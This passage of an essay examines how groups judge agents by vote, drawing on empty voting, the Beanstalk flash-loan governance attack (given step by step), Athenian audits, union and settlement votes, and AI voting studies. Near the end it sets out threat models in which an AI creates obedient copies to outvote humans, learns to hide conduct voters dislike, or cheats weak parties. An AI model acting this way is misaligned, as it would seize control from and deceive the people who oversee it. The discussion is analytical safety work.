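In 2004 the hedge fund Perry Capital owned seven million shares in King Pharmaceuticals, which another drug company, Mylan, had agreed to buy at a high price. Perry would profit if Mylan's shareholders approved the purchase, so it bought almost 10 percent of Mylan and made contracts that passed the risk of owning those shares to others. It could then vote as one of Mylan's largest shareholders, though it would lose nothing if Mylan overpaid. Mylan abandoned the purchase before the vote. *The New Vote Buying* (Henry Hu and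 Bernard Black, 2006) describes the case and uses the term "empty voting" for voting shares without bearing the risk of owning them.

A rule that excludes interested voters should exclude Perry, but only if someone knows about its contracts and its King shares, neither of which would appear on the list of Mylan's shareholders. A group that applies the approval test therefore needs its members, as well as its agent, to disclose their interests. The growers can see who owns which orchard, but they may not know that one of them has already sold this year's crop to the buyer's cousin.

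Investors can also borrow shares just long enough to vote. A company normally gives the votes to whoever holds its shares on a record date some weeks before the meeting. In *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation* (2007), Susan Christoffersen and colleagues found that share lending jumps on that date and borrowers pay almost nothing extra for the votes. They suggest this may improve decisions, since owners who know little may be passing their votes to investors who know more. This is plausible if the borrowers want the company to do well, but people who want it to do badly can borrow shares too.

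The danger is greater in online organisations where members vote with digital tokens and software carries out the result automatically. Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, gave votes to people in proportion to what they had deposited with it. Its rules included an emergency procedure: if a proposal had been public for a day, a two-thirds majority could put it into effect at once. In April 2022 an attacker used this procedure as follows:

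1. He submitted a proposal that would transfer the project's funds to him, and waited a day.
2. He took out flash loans of about $1 billion. These are loans that a borrower must repay within the same transaction, so the lender needs no security.
3. He deposited the borrowed tokens with Beanstalk, which gave him more than two thirds of the votes.
4. He voted for his proposal, and the software sent him the funds.
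5. He repaid the loans and kept what was left.

Everything after the first step happened in a single transaction that took seconds. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept nearly $80 million.

A higher threshold would not have helped much. To control a simple majority, an attacker needs slightly more votes than all the existing members have together, while two thirds takes twice as many as they have and 90 percent takes nine times as many. That would be a serious obstacle if he had to buy the tokens, but he could borrow the money, up to the amount lenders had available. One large lender charged a fee of 0.09 percent at the time, or $900,000 on a loan of $1 billion.

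The case is awkward for the constitutive reading. The proposal was public, the votes were valid under the rules, and a two-thirds majority approved. Anyone who holds that reading but denies that the transfer served the group has to argue that the attacker was not really a member, or at least not a disinterested one. The vote cannot settle that question, because it has to be answered before anyone can know whose votes to count.

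Beanstalk could have protected itself by counting only tokens that members already held when the attacker submitted the proposal, or by leaving several days between approval and execution so that others could react. Like a company's record date, counting earlier holdings lets members who have since sold their tokens vote on the future of a project they no longer own. A group can reduce both problems by requiring voters to have held their stake for some time before the vote and to keep it until the consequences appear, but this also excludes honest newcomers and makes it harder for disappointed members to leave.

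## Votes on officials, union negotiators and lawyers

Tesla asked its shareholders whether they approved of an award, not whether the directors had been faithful. In classical Athens, juries of ordinary citizens judged officials' conduct. Modern unions and lawyers, like companies, usually ask their members or clients to vote on a deal. But a union member who votes no may lose weeks of pay, and an injured client who votes no may wait years for compensation, so these consequences can affect the vote as much as the agent's conduct does.

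### The Athenian audit

In the fourth century BC, people who had held public office in Athens went through an audit called the *euthyna*, usually at the end of the year. It also covered priests and ambassadors. Efstathiou, in *Euthyna procedure in 4th c. Athens*, reconstructs it from damaged and sometimes ambiguous texts:

1. Ten auditors, whom the city drew by lot from all its citizens, checked the official's accounts for embezzlement, bribes and other misuse of money. An official who had handled no public money said so in writing.
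2. The auditors presided over a jury court, where a herald invited accusations. A jury that convicted an official of embezzlement or taking bribes fined him ten times the sum. It is uncertain whether officials with clean accounts also had to appear.
3. Ten examiners, one from each of the city's tribes, then sat in the marketplace, probably for three days. Anyone who wished could hand in a written complaint about the official's conduct, with a proposed penalty.
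4. The examiner decided whether there was a case to answer. If the complaint concerned the public, he passed it to the magistrates who brought such cases to court.
5. The accuser prosecuted, and the jury's verdict was final.

If an Athenian official's accounts were in order and nobody complained, he passed without a jury voting on his general conduct. One citizen who had found something could start a case, so the Athenians didn't need thousands of people to study every official's record. This partly solves the problem of rational ignorance, but only if somebody has a reason to look. In Athens that person was often a political enemy, who might also have a reason to accuse an honest man.

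### An ambassador on trial

In 346 BC Athens sent ambassadors, including Aeschines and Demosthenes, to conclude a peace with King Philip II of Macedon. The two fell out over the mission. Aeschines assured the Assembly, the mass meeting of citizens, that Philip would spare Athens's allies, the Phocians. The Assembly was pleased enough to elect him to another embassy. Demosthenes and an associate, Timarchus, lodged a complaint against Aeschines at his audit. Philip then crushed the Phocians.

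In his speech for the prosecution, *On the False Embassy* (1926 translation), Demosthenes told the jurors that an ambassador must answer for five things:

- His reports, because the Assembly decides well only if they are true.
- His advice, because citizens trust an ambassador to understand his own mission.
- His instructions, which he must follow if the Assembly has told him what to say and do.
- His timing, because a city may never recover an opportunity that its ambassador deliberately gives away.
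- His honesty. The law forbade ambassadors to take any reward at all, even one that did the city no harm.

The growers could use the same list. A negotiator would pass if she reported every offer truthfully, advised sensibly, respected the minimum price, signed before the fruit spoiled and took no bribes, even if the price of fruit doubled a week later. All five standards concern what she did with what she knew at the time, so the growers would not be judging her in hindsight. All nine would also be answering the same questions.

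Aeschines was not tried until 343 BC, so the jurors had plenty of hindsight. He had first removed one of his accusers, Timarchus, by prosecuting him over his private life, which cost Timarchus his rights as a citizen. Demosthenes then waited. Efstathiou thinks he needed opinion to turn against the peace, as it had by the time a court sentenced Philocrates, after whom the treaty was named, to death in his absence. In the translation published by Perseus, an online library of ancient texts, Demosthenes himself warns that such trials depend as much on the conditions of the hour as on the facts. A group that lets an agent's accuser choose the date of the vote therefore gives the accuser a considerable advantage. Demosthenes also complains, in a 1912 translation of the speech, that people had been canvassing the jurors at the drawing of lots.

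An ancient life of Aeschines, also in Perseus, reports that the jury acquitted him by thirty votes with the help of Eubulus, an influential politician. The biographer Plutarch, in the *Life of Demosthenes* published by Lexundria, doubted that the case had come to trial. An ancient dictionary gives 501 as the number of jurors at audits. If a jury of that size tried the case, a thirty-vote margin would mean a vote of roughly 265 to 235.

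On Condorcet's assumptions, with each juror right 60 percent of the time, a margin of thirty votes for acquittal would multiply the odds of innocence by nearly 200,000. But such a jury would usually have split about 300 to 200, whether Aeschines was guilty or innocent. The closer result suggests that the assumptions were wrong, as one would expect when all the jurors had heard the same speeches. The acquittal is weak evidence that Aeschines was faithful, and historians still disagree about whether he took Philip's money.

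### A verdict the Athenians regretted

The clearest Athenian example of a false rejection came from the Assembly rather than an audit. In 406 BC an Athenian fleet defeated the Spartans near the Arginusae islands, but its generals failed to rescue the crews of their own wrecked ships. The Athenians removed the generals from command, and the Assembly then judged them itself.

In the historian Xenophon's account, which Perseids publishes in translation, a citizen named Euryptolemus argued that a storm had made the rescue impossible. He wanted a separate trial for each general, while the city's council had proposed a single vote on all of them. The Assembly first sided with him, but after an objection it voted again and chose the single vote. It condemned eight generals, and the six who were in Athens were put to death. According to the same account, the Athenians repented not long afterwards.

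Judging the generals together was a serious mistake because they had not all done the same thing. According to Xenophon, one of them had been on a sinking ship and needed rescuing himself. Growers who held a single vote on their whole bargaining team could likewise punish the member who had argued against a bad contract.

More information would not obviously have prevented the verdict, since the Assembly had heard about the storm. It had also heard a survivor say that drowning men had asked him to report the generals for abandoning them. Voters also had reason to fear their neighbours, and people who are afraid don't vote independently, however much they know. When several citizens challenged the proposal as unlawful, the crowd shouted that nobody should stop the people from doing as they wished. One speaker then moved to judge the objectors by the same vote as the generals, and in Perseids'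 translation the crowd roared its approval.

Regret does not prove that the first verdict was wrong, because people can change their minds for bad reasons, and Xenophon had little sympathy for the democracy. But the storm gave the Athenians a good reason to change theirs. In a passage that Perseids also publishes, Euryptolemus had warned them that they might kill an innocent man and that repenting afterward would be useless. A group that can't reverse a penalty can at least wait and vote again before carrying it out.

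### What a no vote costs union members

Union negotiators who reach a tentative agreement with an employer usually put it to a vote of the members. American law leaves these votes to each union's rules. Members see the terms, often in summary, but rarely the offers their negotiators turned down or the arguments made in private, partly for the reasons given earlier for keeping bargaining secret. The vote therefore measures members' opinion of the deal directly and their opinion of the negotiators only indirectly.

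In September 2024, leaders of the machinists' union at Boeing, the aircraft maker, asked 33,000 workers to accept a contract with a 25 percent raise over four years. The union's negotiators backed the deal unanimously. *Boeing machinists vote to strike after 95% reject contract* (Koenig and Valdes, 2024) reports that 94.6 percent of those voting rejected it and 96 percent voted to strike. Under the union's rules, the rejected contract would still have taken effect if fewer than two thirds had voted to strike.

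Jon Holden, the local union president, had recommended the deal because the union could not guarantee that a strike would win more, he told members in a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2024). In October Boeing offered 35 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boeing CEO’s Effort to Rebuild Planemaker Suffers Strike Setback* (2024). The negotiators made no recommendation this time, according to their statement in North Platte Post's *Boeing workers reject new labor contract, extending strike* (2024), and 64 percent voted no. In November the leaders recommended an offer of 38 percent with a larger signing bonus, and 59 percent accepted it.

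The strike had lasted just over seven weeks. Boeing put average pay at $75,608 a year, or about $1,450 a week, and Koenig and Valdes report strike pay of $150 a week. A typical worker therefore gave up a little over $9,000. The extra 13 percentage points are worth nearly $10,000 a year once the full raise applies, so a worker who stays for the whole contract should come out ahead.

The vote doesn't show whether the negotiators were unfaithful in September, because they may have given in too early or Boeing may never have offered more without a strike. Members also had other reasons to vote no. Many were still angry about concessions on pensions and health care going back to 2008. One worker told Koenig and Valdes he hoped the second offer would be what members were looking for, which suggests he treated the vote as a bargaining move. The parent union praised the negotiating teams while backing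 the members who had rejected their deal (IAM, 2024). Members who expect a no vote to bring a better offer may reject even an excellent negotiator's deal.

Voting no does not always benefit the members. In August 2025 about 3,200 workers at Boeing's military factories around St. Louis went on strike after rejecting the company's offers. They rejected further offers in September and October, the October one by only about 51 percent to 49. In November, after more than three months on strike, they accepted a contract with about the same general raise as the offer they had rejected in September.

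Members can also vote no at little risk. In September 2025, 99.1 percent of Air Canada flight attendants who voted rejected the pay terms their union had negotiated, according to the union. The two sides had already agreed that a no vote would send pay to mediation and, if necessary, to an arbitrator, without another strike. The terms may well have been poor, but members also had little to fear from rejecting them. The Boeing workers who accepted their contract in November 2024 had to weigh any doubts about it against more weeks without wages, so their vote is weaker evidence that they were satisfied than the flight attendants' vote is that they were dissatisfied.

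### A contract that lost the vote and took effect

In 2018 the Teamsters union negotiated a five-year contract for workers at the parcel company UPS. Its critics objected especially to a new, lower-paid class of drivers. Members received leaflets and summaries, could ask questions in conference calls, and could vote by telephone or computer and change their vote until the ballot closed. The figures come from the Teamsters' *UPS and UPS Freight Contract Ratification Update* (2018):

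| | Members | Share of those voting |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible to vote | 209,043 | |
| Voted | 92,604 | |
| Voted yes | 42,356 | 46% |
| Voted no | 50,248 | 54% |

A union declared a contract ratified even though 54 percent of the members who voted had rejected it. Under the union's constitution, if fewer than half the eligible members voted on an employer's final offer, only a two-thirds majority could reject it, and turnout was 44 percent.

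Under this rule, members who supported the contract could hurt its chances by voting yes. Another 11,918 voters would have brought turnout to half, and a simple majority could then have rejected the contract. Even if 9,904 of them had voted yes and only 2,014 no, the contract would have failed by two votes. At UPS Freight, a separate division, 62 percent of voters opposed their own contract on the same night. That rejection counted because turnout was 66 percent, but it would not have counted with the same split and turnout below half.

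Some protection against low turnout is defensible, because a small, angry minority shouldn't be able to force everyone into a strike, and only 24 percent of eligible UPS members voted no. But even fewer, 20 percent, voted yes. HuffPost suggests that part-time workers may not have voted because the contract affected them less, in which case not voting didn't mean they approved of it.

Whether the leaders had a choice is disputed. The Teamsters insisted that the rule left their negotiators no option. A driver who watched the count told Labor Notes, in *Teamster Brass Overrule Member 'No' Vote at UPS*, that invoking the rule was a political choice and that the leaders had not invoked it over the previous contract. The rule's wording gives the critics some support, since it required negotiators to accept the final offer "or such additional provisions as can be negotiated". In either case, the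 people whose work members were voting on also announced what the vote meant.

Members could also judge their leaders separately, in union elections. Anger over the decision helped Sean O'Brien rise to the union's presidency, which he won in 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *UPS Workers Have Easier Path to Tank Deal Under New Union Limits*. That year the union's convention changed the rules so that a simple majority can reject a contract, whatever the turnout. According to Teamsters for a Democratic Union, a group of members who campaigned against the two-thirds rule, the union required a two-thirds vote to reject a final offer at any turnout in 1940, then limited that rule to low-turnout votes in 1987.

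Turnout in the next UPS vote, in 2023, rose to 58 percent, and members approved the contract by a large majority. But local groups also vote on their own supplements, and the national contract can't take effect until all of them pass. As Teamsters for Democratic Union's *UPS Teamsters Overwhelmingly Approve New Contract, Capping Year-Long Campaign* reports, one supplement covering 174 workers in Florida failed, which held up a contract that 260,335 people could vote on. The Florida workers then approved a revised supplement by 80 votes to 8. As with the small-fruit growers, a separate vote protected a minority by letting it delay everyone else.

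### Clients who settle together

When one lawyer represents many injured people, the defendant may offer a single sum to end all their claims. The lawyer then has to divide the money among clients who each want more of it. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.8(g), which most states follow in some form, forbids such a settlement unless every client gives informed consent in a signed document. The lawyer must tell each client about all the claims and what everyone else is getting or giving up.

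In 2001 a group of lawyers in Kentucky negotiated a $200 million settlement for about 440 people who had taken the diet drug fen-phen. The lawyers hid the total from their clients and paid them less than half of it. A federal jury later convicted two of the lawyers of conspiring to commit fraud. If the clients had seen the full list of payments, they would have been able to uncover the scheme by adding them up.

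Getting everyone's consent is hard even if the offer is good. If each of 100 clients is 99 percent likely to accept, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them accept is only 37 percent. A defendant may also pay extra to be rid of every claim, which gives each client a reason to hold out for a share of the extra.

The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law of Aggregate Litigation* (2010) proposed letting clients give up their individual vetoes by agreeing in advance, in writing, to be bound by the vote of a substantial majority. Discussions of the proposal usually take "substantial majority" to mean 75 percent. The lawyer would have to explain to clients that they could keep their vetoes, and she could not make the decision herself. If a settlement treated different kinds of client very differently, each kind would vote separately. Clients could also ask a court to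 review whether the settlement was fair.

Supporters say that adults should be free to trade a veto for more bargaining power, as people do when they join a union. The main objection is that clients who sign before an offer exists can't know what they are giving up, and they rely on advice from the lawyer who wants them to sign. A majority could also take money from the rest, as five of the nine growers could.

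Courts have not generally accepted agreements in which clients promise beforehand to follow a majority vote on a settlement. In *Tax Authority v. Jackson Hewitt* (2006), New Jersey's highest court held that the state's rule on group settlements forbids such agreements, though it enforced the settlement in that case because the law had been unclear.

Even a rule that protects every client's veto can leave clients without much choice. In 2007 the drug company Merck offered $4.85 billion to settle tens of thousands of claims over its painkiller Vioxx, on condition that at least 85 percent of claimants in each of several groups joined. Participating lawyers had to recommend the deal to all their eligible clients and, as far as ethical rules allowed, stop representing those who refused. A client could still say no, but she might then have to find a new lawyer willing to pursue Merck for her alone.

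### Incentives instead of votes

In a class action, the lawyer represents people, most of whom never hired her. They can usually leave the class or object to a settlement, but they don't vote on it. A judge must decide whether the settlement is fair. Many scholars regard the members' lack of control as the main defect of class actions. Almendares, in *The Undemocratic Class Action* (2023), argues that voting would make class members worse off.

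His argument concerns expert advice. Suppose thousands of growers sue a buyer for fixing prices, and someone must set the lowest offer they will accept. If the growers had all the facts, they would choose $60 million. The lawyer knows the facts but has more to lose from a defeat, so she prefers $50 million. If the growers decide, she may tell them that $40 million is enough, to bring them closer to her view. They suspect this but don't know how far to adjust upwards, and they choose $70 million. They reject an offer of $65 million that they should have accepted. An honest lawyer who recommends $50 million does even worse, because they adjust by the same amount and choose $80 million.

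The last result depends on growers being unable to tell honest lawyers from manipulative ones. If honest lawyers were common, the growers would adjust less. But the basic problem remains in the model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that Almendares builds on. In a standard version, the right minimum is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $100 million. Only the lawyer knows it, and she prefers a figure lower by a fixed amount. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) when the lawyer decides, and when the growers decide after hearing the most informative advice they can believe.

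| Lawyer prefers a minimum that is too low by | Typical error if she decides | Typical error if growers decide |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $12.6 million |
| $10 million | $10 million | $17.6 million |
| $20 million | $20 million | $24.7 million |
| $30 million | $30 million | $28.9 million |
| $40 million | $40 million | $28.9 million |

In the second row, the growers can believe the lawyer only when she says whether the right figure is above or below $70 million. If she gave more precise advice, she would be tempted to distort it. So they choose either $85 million or $35 million, without using most of what she knows. They do better to decide for themselves only when her bias exceeds about $29 million, and at that level they can't believe anything she says.

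Almendares thinks most class lawyers are on the safe side of this line. A lawyer paid a share of the winnings earns more when the class does, and she wants a reputation for winning. He compares her with a chief executive paid in shares, though the dispute over Musk's award suggests that such pay can itself be a reason to doubt an agent's loyalty. He also argues that votes would encourage pandering, since clients seldom learn whether a different legal strategy would have worked better.

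Almendares concedes that the lawyer's interests can diverge from the class's in a settlement. In some settlements, class members receive coupons for the defendant's products while the lawyer receives cash. In others, the defendant promises a large fund but makes claiming so tedious that few people bother. A lawyer whose fee is 25 percent of a $60 million fund earns $15 million even if members collect only $6 million. Almendares wants judges to look for arrangements like these, because spotting them is easier than estimating what a case is worth. Basing the fee on what members collect would reduce it to $1.5 million in this example and give the lawyer a reason to make claiming easy.

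This is good advice, but a settlement can pass such a check and still be disloyal. Suppose the defendant offers $40 million in cash, while a trial would bring in $60 million on average. The lawyer gets 25 percent of either sum, so a trial would raise her fee by $5 million on average. If a trial would also take $8 million more of her work, she is better off settling, though the growers lose $15 million on average after her fee. Her fee has the form that Almendares recommends. He answers that lawyers now do much of their work before a court allows a class action to proceed. That helps if only $2 million of work remains, because she then gains by going to trial. A judge should therefore ask how much work remains as well as how the fee is calculated.

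Giving power to better-informed members does not clearly solve the problem either. Under a 1995 American law, courts presume that the investor with the largest financial stake should lead a class action over securities such as shares. Almendares cites a study by Lynn Baker, Michael Perino and Charles Silver that found the law had not worked as intended. Large investors may also want to stay on good terms with the company they are suing. In *Lazy Oil v. Witco*, which Almendares also discusses, knowledgeable class representatives opposed a settlement even though their chances at trial were poor.

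He compares a lawyer who decides with members who decide after hearing her advice. The approval test is different because the agent acts first and the members then examine what she did. Members who can't judge her legal strategy might still notice that she turned down a higher offer or never told them about one. A class could let the lawyer decide and use a vote to tell the judge which settlements need a closer look, without giving the members a veto.

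The case against voting is also weaker for people with serious injuries than for class members who each stand to receive $20. An injured client has good reason to study the offer, and she knows better than her lawyer whether she can wait three years for a trial. The lawyer may know what the claim is worth on average, but a client who needs an operation this year may reasonably accept much less.

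## Group votes on AI agents and their proposals

An AI system can practice in millions of simulated elections before any real person votes on its work, while a lawyer who needs her clients' approval may face only a few such votes in her career. Experiments have found that people often vote for what such a system proposes. In each experiment, people voted on something the system had produced, such as a rule or a paragraph, and never on its whole conduct.

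### A rule designed to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained a system to divide money in a way that players would vote for. In each round of a four-player game, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same number, between 2 and 10. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a "referee" divided it among the players.

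The researchers compared the AI system's rule with three standard ones. The table shows what the standard rules would pay if the advantaged player put in 5 of his 10 coins and the others each put in all 4 of theirs. The last column gives the share of real votes that the AI system's rule won against each of them, across all the endowments tested.

| Standard rule | Advantaged player gets | Each other player gets | Votes for the AI system's rule |
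|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 | 66% of 776 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 | 61% of 740 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their own coins that players contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 | 55% of 1,744 |

Equal shares reward players who contribute nothing, and contributions fell over time under that rule. The second rule preserves the gap between rich and poor. The third gives the advantaged player little reason to contribute, because he puts in 10 coins and gets only 8.8 back even if everybody contributes everything. The AI system's rule resembled the third but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. In the most unequal games, it did no better than the third rule.

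To find this rule, the researchers first trained simulated players to imitate how people had played in pilot games. The pilot players' votes depended mostly on what they received relative to their own endowment, so the simulated players' votes did too. The system then adjusted its rule to win those votes. Figures in the preprint by Koster and colleagues imply about 20 million simulated votes. Finally, real people played ten rounds under each of two referees and voted for the one they wanted to play under again.

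These voters were unusually well informed, because after every round they saw what each player had contributed and how the referee had divided the fund. However, they did not know which referee was the AI system, and neither referee gave reasons.

Their ballot, however, asked which referee they preferred, not whether either had served the group. If real players voted as the pilot players had, they judged mostly by their own payments. After the vote, the researchers asked separately which referee would be fairer, better for everyone, and better for the player personally. A group that wants to know whether an agent served all its members could put the question about what is better for everyone on the ballot.

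The system was trained to win votes, so its victories show that the training worked. They are weaker evidence that it served the group, which has to be measured another way. It did fairly well by one such measure, combining high total earnings with low inequality better than its rivals did.

The AI system also beat people who had the same goal. The researchers trained 61 former players for about an hour as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Of 244 new players, 62 percent preferred the AI system. The human referees had given poorer players too little credit for contributing a large share of what they had.

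The researchers also trained a second system on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, it paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who could outvote the richest. In practice the richest player stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57 percent of 736 players preferred the original system. The majority had a reason to want the richest player treated decently, because they needed that player's contributions.

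*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a later review, describes a version of the method that doesn't require researchers to supply rival rules. People first play two games under a random rule and vote for the one they preferred. A new system then trains on simulated copies of those voters. After about seven rounds, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules that people had devised.

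The review also warns that such a system has no guaranteed protection against strategic voters. People who know their votes will train it may try to influence what it learns. A grower with large fruit might vote against every fair rule during the trials so that the final system pays more for size.

### Statements that a group could accept

Tacchetti and colleagues also point out that votes alone are a limited version of democracy because they leave out discussion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested an AI system that mediates between people who disagree. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, describe the procedure and use data from 1,662 of these discussions, with 2,290 participants:

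1. Three to five people in the United Kingdom read a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income.
2. Each person writes an opinion.
3. The mediator, a language model (an AI system that produces text), drafts a statement for the group.
4. Each person writes a criticism of the draft.
5. The mediator revises the statement.

Participants preferred the AI system's statements to those written by human mediators and to the opinions of individual participants. But they approved only a paragraph and never saw one another's opinions or criticisms, so a participant could tell whether she accepted the statement but not whether the mediator had ignored somebody else.

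This mattered more because the mediator was trained to maximize average approval. If four people rate a statement 7 out of 7 and the fifth rates it 1, its average is 5.8, which is higher than the average of a statement that all five rate 5.

### AI systems that vote for shareholders

AI systems could also cast votes for people. A mutual fund pools money from many investors, and its managers usually vote the fund's shares. Some fund companies now let investors pick a voting policy from a menu, but when the fund company Vanguard tried this, only 2 percent of eligible investors took part. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each investor an AI representative, which would work like this:

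1. The investor answers multiple-choice and open-ended questions about her background and views, both when she joins and from time to time afterwards.
2. A language model estimates the chance that she would support each proposal. The fund can give one general model each investor's answers in turn, or train a model further on people's past choices. The second method may be more accurate, but a model that has trained only on environmental votes may do badly on other subjects.
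3. The fund weights each estimate by the investor's stake and adds them up. It then splits its votes in that proportion or casts them all with the majority.
4. The representative tells the investor how it voted and why.
5. She can add context, correct a misreading or change her preferences, and the system uses this in later votes.

Small choices in the third step can decide the result. Suppose three investors own 40, 30 and 30 percent of a fund, and the model estimates their chances of supporting a proposal at 60, 60 and 10 percent. If the fund rounds each estimate to a yes or a no, support is 70 percent. If it instead adds the unrounded estimates, weighted by ownership, support is 45 percent. An investor who reads only her own representative's report would not learn that rounding had changed the outcome.

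Fulay and colleagues hope that representatives will eventually predict how an investor would vote if she had the time and knowledge to study each proposal. This resembles Connolly's idea that people's interests are what they would choose with fuller experience. But it makes her objection to a vote hard to interpret, because the system may have misread her or she may be wrong about what she would think after studying the question. Fulay and colleagues suggest showing her the reasoned conclusion and letting her accept or reject it. She would make the final decision, but a persuasive explanation might win her over even when the vote was a mistake.

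Someone without time to vote on hundreds of proposals a year won't have time to read hundreds of explanations either. An easier check would be to ask her now and then to vote before she sees how her representative voted. If the two agree on 18 proposals out of 20, the true rate of agreement is probably between 68 and 99 percent. Even that may not be impressive, because if she supports nine proposals in ten, a system that always votes yes would match her about as often.

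Checks by individual investors can also miss errors that affect the whole fund. If one model misreads a proposal, it may misread it for every investor, much as a proxy adviser's mistake spreads to everyone who follows its advice. Fulay and colleagues add that language models may predict the views of some groups better than others, though they cite evidence that detailed personal information reduces this bias. A fund should therefore report how accurate its representatives are for different kinds of investor, because a high average can hide poor accuracy for a minority.

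### How closely a stand-in matches the person

The proposal for shareholders included no test, but Jarrett and colleagues had tried something similar with data from the AI mediator. They trained language models to write a participant's criticism of the draft statement, given the question, her opinion and the draft. They then tested the models on 462 people and 330 discussions held out from training.

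They argue that a good representative need not use the same words as the person it stands for. What counts is whether the group reaches an outcome of equal value to its members. Their measure is roughly:

Gap = the largest difference, over a set of decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes, between the expected value of the outcome with the real members and with their stand-ins

A stand-in for the growers could complain about delivery dates in its own way, as long as the growers ended up with an equally good contract. The measure uses the worst case across procedures because a stand-in may do well under one and badly under another. The experiment used only one procedure, the AI mediator, and measured the average difference.

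Predicted agreement with the final statement fell significantly when models without the extra training replaced one or all of the participants, but fell little or not at all when the models had that training. Larger models also imitated people better than smaller ones.

Jarrett and colleagues used one model to predict how much participants would agree with the statements and another to compare the texts. No participant judged the agent that represented them. The researchers accept that human endorsement is the strongest test of a representative. They also say they built their representatives for simulations and do not advocate using them to replace accountable people in real decisions.

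Judging a stand-in by the group's outcome can also hide a failure. One participant supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The larger trained model gave the same warning, but the smaller one wrote only that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured the nuances well. Losing the warning might not change the group's final statement, because the researchers noticed that the mediator tends to disregard criticisms that differ from the rest. A stand-in can therefore omit a lone dissenter's objection and still score well. The dissenter probably wouldn't consider that stand-in faithful, so a group should compare the stand-in's arguments with the member's, as well as the outcomes.

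### Opening the logs and voting agents out

None of these studies let people read everything an AI agent had done and then dismiss it. *Half-baked alignment idea*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, comes closer to the approval test. The original post suggests training AI agents in a simulated world where they need one another's help, so that they learn to respect weaker agents. A commenter proposed judging an agent's cooperation by whether others, who could check complete logs of its actions, knowledge and thinking, would want to vote it out. An agent that was voted out would lose its power to make decisions and use resources.

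A critic asked why anyone who could reliably read an AI's thoughts would need the vote, since they could just train the AI to have good ones. The commenter replied that nobody knows how to tell good thoughts from bad in every possible situation. The approval test is attractive for the same reason.

The critic's more damaging objection was that an AI might build many small, obedient AIs and use their votes to remove anyone it disliked. If AI systems could vote alongside the nine growers, an agent would need only ten obedient AIs to outvote them. The agent could also keep these votes, while Beanstalk's attacker had borrowed his and had to return them within seconds.

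The original poster conceded that this was a legitimate point. The commenter replied that each human should have one vote, and that AIs should have only as much authority as humans entrust to them. Tasks that need a lot of authority would go to many AIs and people together. The original poster's follow-up, *More thoughts resulting from my previous post*, proposed teaching AIs that it is bad to hurt or kill agents that nobody can copy, a category meant to cover humans. The same distinction explains why giving AIs votes is risky, since an agent that can copy voters can create a majority.

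Allowing only humans to vote blocks the most direct way to manufacture a majority, but AI representatives could make it possible again. If investors let AI systems vote for them, one company's model might cast most of the humans' votes, perhaps on the conduct of an agent that runs on the same model. A group that uses both an AI agent and AI representatives should have its members vote personally on whether to keep the agent.

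An agent might also learn to please voters instead of serving them. The critic argued that rewarding agents for convincing others starts an arms race, in which deceivers find new tricks as fast as others learn to detect them. The original author replied that altruism is hard to fake, which is why humans evolved some genuine altruism. The critic doubted that this would be enough where resources are scarce and cooperation brings little benefit.

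That reply is stronger when voters can see more of what the agent does. In Koster and colleagues' game, a system trained purely to please voters had little room to deceive them, because they saw every payment. If an agent can hide part of its conduct, the same training rewards it for hiding whatever voters would dislike. The critic also described agents that generally cooperate but cheat those too weak or inattentive to vote them out. Voters can also mistake harmless conduct for harm, for example by taking a friendly pat on the back for an attack.

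An agent's rivals can also abuse votes to remove it. The commenter proposed letting others examine the logs of both sides. This rule is useful for any group because accusers have their own motives, as did the political enemies who brought charges in Athens. But it roughly doubles the reading, and it works only if both logs are complete and members can understand them. The commenter admitted that the scheme was not foolproof and claimed only that an attempt to seize power would be unlikely to go completely unnoticed.

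### When the AI serves a majority

Even if every voter is human, honest and fully informed, the majority may approve of an AI that badly harms everyone else. Another forum post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, argues that many proposals for what a powerful AI should aim at are versions of one idea, an AI that does what a group wants, and that this idea has an inherent problem. A group and a person are different kinds of thing, so doing what the group wants may be terrible for a person in it.

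One such proposal is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, which asks an AI to work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. In this version, delegates for every person negotiate over what the AI should do. Critics object that the bargaining rules favour people who want to hurt others. Suppose all nine growers must sign a contract, and one of them would happily let the harvest rot to ruin a neighbour he hates. The others may give him a lot to get his signature. A grower who only wants a good price can't credibly make that threat.

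In *a problem with the most recently published version of cev*, a discussion of this objection, one commenter doubts that a real superintelligent AI would have values as tidy as the proposal assumes. Another argument is that people negotiate only when they expect to do better than by refusing, so a powerful group might prefer to get rid of a minority. That weakens the case against these particular bargaining rules but gives the minority no reason to feel safer.

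The objection is strongest when the AI is very powerful. Human majorities usually need something from minorities, such as work or taxes, just as the poorer players in the coin game needed the richest one's contributions. If an AI could do all the work itself, the majority would lose this reason for restraint, and the AI might also stop the minority from leaving. An AI that only negotiates fruit contracts is much less dangerous, as long as dissenting growers can sell elsewhere.

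Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority. They consider this less of a problem in their game, where the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one, and they suggest building protections for minorities into the system's training goal, as many countries do in law. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest choosing carefully whose votes the system learns from and using more sophisticated voting rules. Either way, somebody has to decide before the vote what the minority is owed, and the majority must not be able to cancel it afterwards. For the growers, this might mean building the AI agent so that it cannot sign a contract that pays anyone less than a guaranteed minimum, even if five of them tell it to.

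## Whether members can judge an AI agent from its record

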